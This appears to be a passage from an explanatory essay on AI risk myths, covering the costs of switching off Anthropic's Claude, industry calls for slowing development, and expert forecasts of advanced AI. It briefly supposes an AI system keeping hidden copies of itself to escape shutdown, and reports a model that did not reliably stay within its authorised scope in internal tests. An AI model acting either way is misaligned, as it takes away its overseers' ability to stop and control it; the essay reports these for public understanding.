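### "We can always switch it off"

In a 2016 interview with Wired, Barack Obama joked that you just need "somebody close to the power cord". This is still mostly true, technically, for the leading companies' models, because they run on servers that their developers own or rent, and the developers can stop them. It is already false for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall all the copies. It would also be false for a system that had hidden copies of itself elsewhere.

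People who can switch off an AI system may not be willing to, and Anthropic's accounts show how much doing so could cost. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic can't cancel most of its large cloud contracts.

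If Anthropic switched Claude off for a month, it might lose about $5.6 billion in revenue, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it would still owe roughly $5.9 billion in bills. Businesses that rely on Claude would suffer too, and many would move to a competitor whose model might be no safer.

The evidence of danger might also be ambiguous. Any airline would ground a plane with an engine on fire, but it might hesitate over an odd noise that one mechanic heard and another didn't. The people deciding about an AI system would have to weigh a definite, immediate loss against a danger that their own experts disagreed about, as the committee does in *AI 2027*.

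Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, its senior executives, its board and a trust that elects most of the board can veto big advances in capability, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But he calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The policy also dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was low enough.

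People can switch off most of today's leading AI systems, but they may become less willing to do so as more comes to depend on those systems. They can keep shutdown practical by preparing for it. A hospital that practises working without its AI system, or a company that keeps an older model ready to take over, has much less to lose by switching off its current system.

### "It is inevitable, and experts agree on when"

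The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" by 2045, when he expects people to have merged with machines and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold. AI Myths uses him as its main example of misplaced confidence. Precise dates make superintelligence sound as if it will arrive on schedule whatever anyone does. Altman's claim that we are "past the event horizon" gives a similar impression, because nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can come back.

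Competition does make AI development hard to slow down. According to HotHardware, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a company that slowed down alone would only change who was in front. It wanted a global arrangement, with ways to verify that everyone complied. Anthropic asked for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as quoted in Hindustan Times, but Fortune (2026) reported this as a call for an industrywide pause.

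Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and that progress would still seem fast, according to Observer. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that several other AI leaders joined him in calling for a slowdown.

Opponents had already questioned Anthropic's motives in June. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, who accused the company of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic, ahead of its share offering, was promoting an option it didn't plan to take.

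The filing partly supports Marcus. Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not "pace the frontier", as supporters of a slowdown call it, unless the whole industry does, and that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. But in answer to another critic, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company a good deal, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were real but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

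Other opponents simply want AI to advance quickly. Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) reports the American president's position. Mark Zuckerberg's position is more mixed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), he suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but pointed out that his own company had held back a model.

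OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the clearest evidence that companies can choose to go slower, and that the pace of development depends partly on what people decide. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). These were one company's responses to particular problems, and they don't show that rivals could agree on a long slowdown.

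Experts also disagree about how AI will develop. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 described a similar path from AI that codes well to AI that does research. Hardly anyone called self-improvement impossible, but in 16 of the interviews researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth, mostly for technical reasons such as limits on computing power.

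Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One researcher who had worked inside a company told Field and colleagues that people there had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks looking like a crackpot. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, so the difference in opinion may come as much from who joins as from the influence of working there.

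We can't infer from the interviews what most AI researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used Claude to sort some of the answers. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. They do show that well-informed people looked at similar evidence in 2025 and drew different conclusions.

Forecasts of dates disagree even more. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the results. The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions from anyone, and its dates in the table come from its July 2026 question list.

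| Who | What they were predicting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | An AI that can create its own successor with no human involvement | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
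| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. An AI could design its own successor and still be worse than a good lawyer at some parts of the lawyer's job, so Clark and the expert panel could both be right. None of the rows is a forecast of superintelligence. The eighteen-year difference between Metaculus and the panel is hard to explain by wording alone. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

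Every forecast in the table also depends on a guess about how companies and governments will behave. If they agreed to slow down, or if a frightened government took over the research and sped it up, the dates could be badly wrong even if the forecasters understood the technology perfectly.
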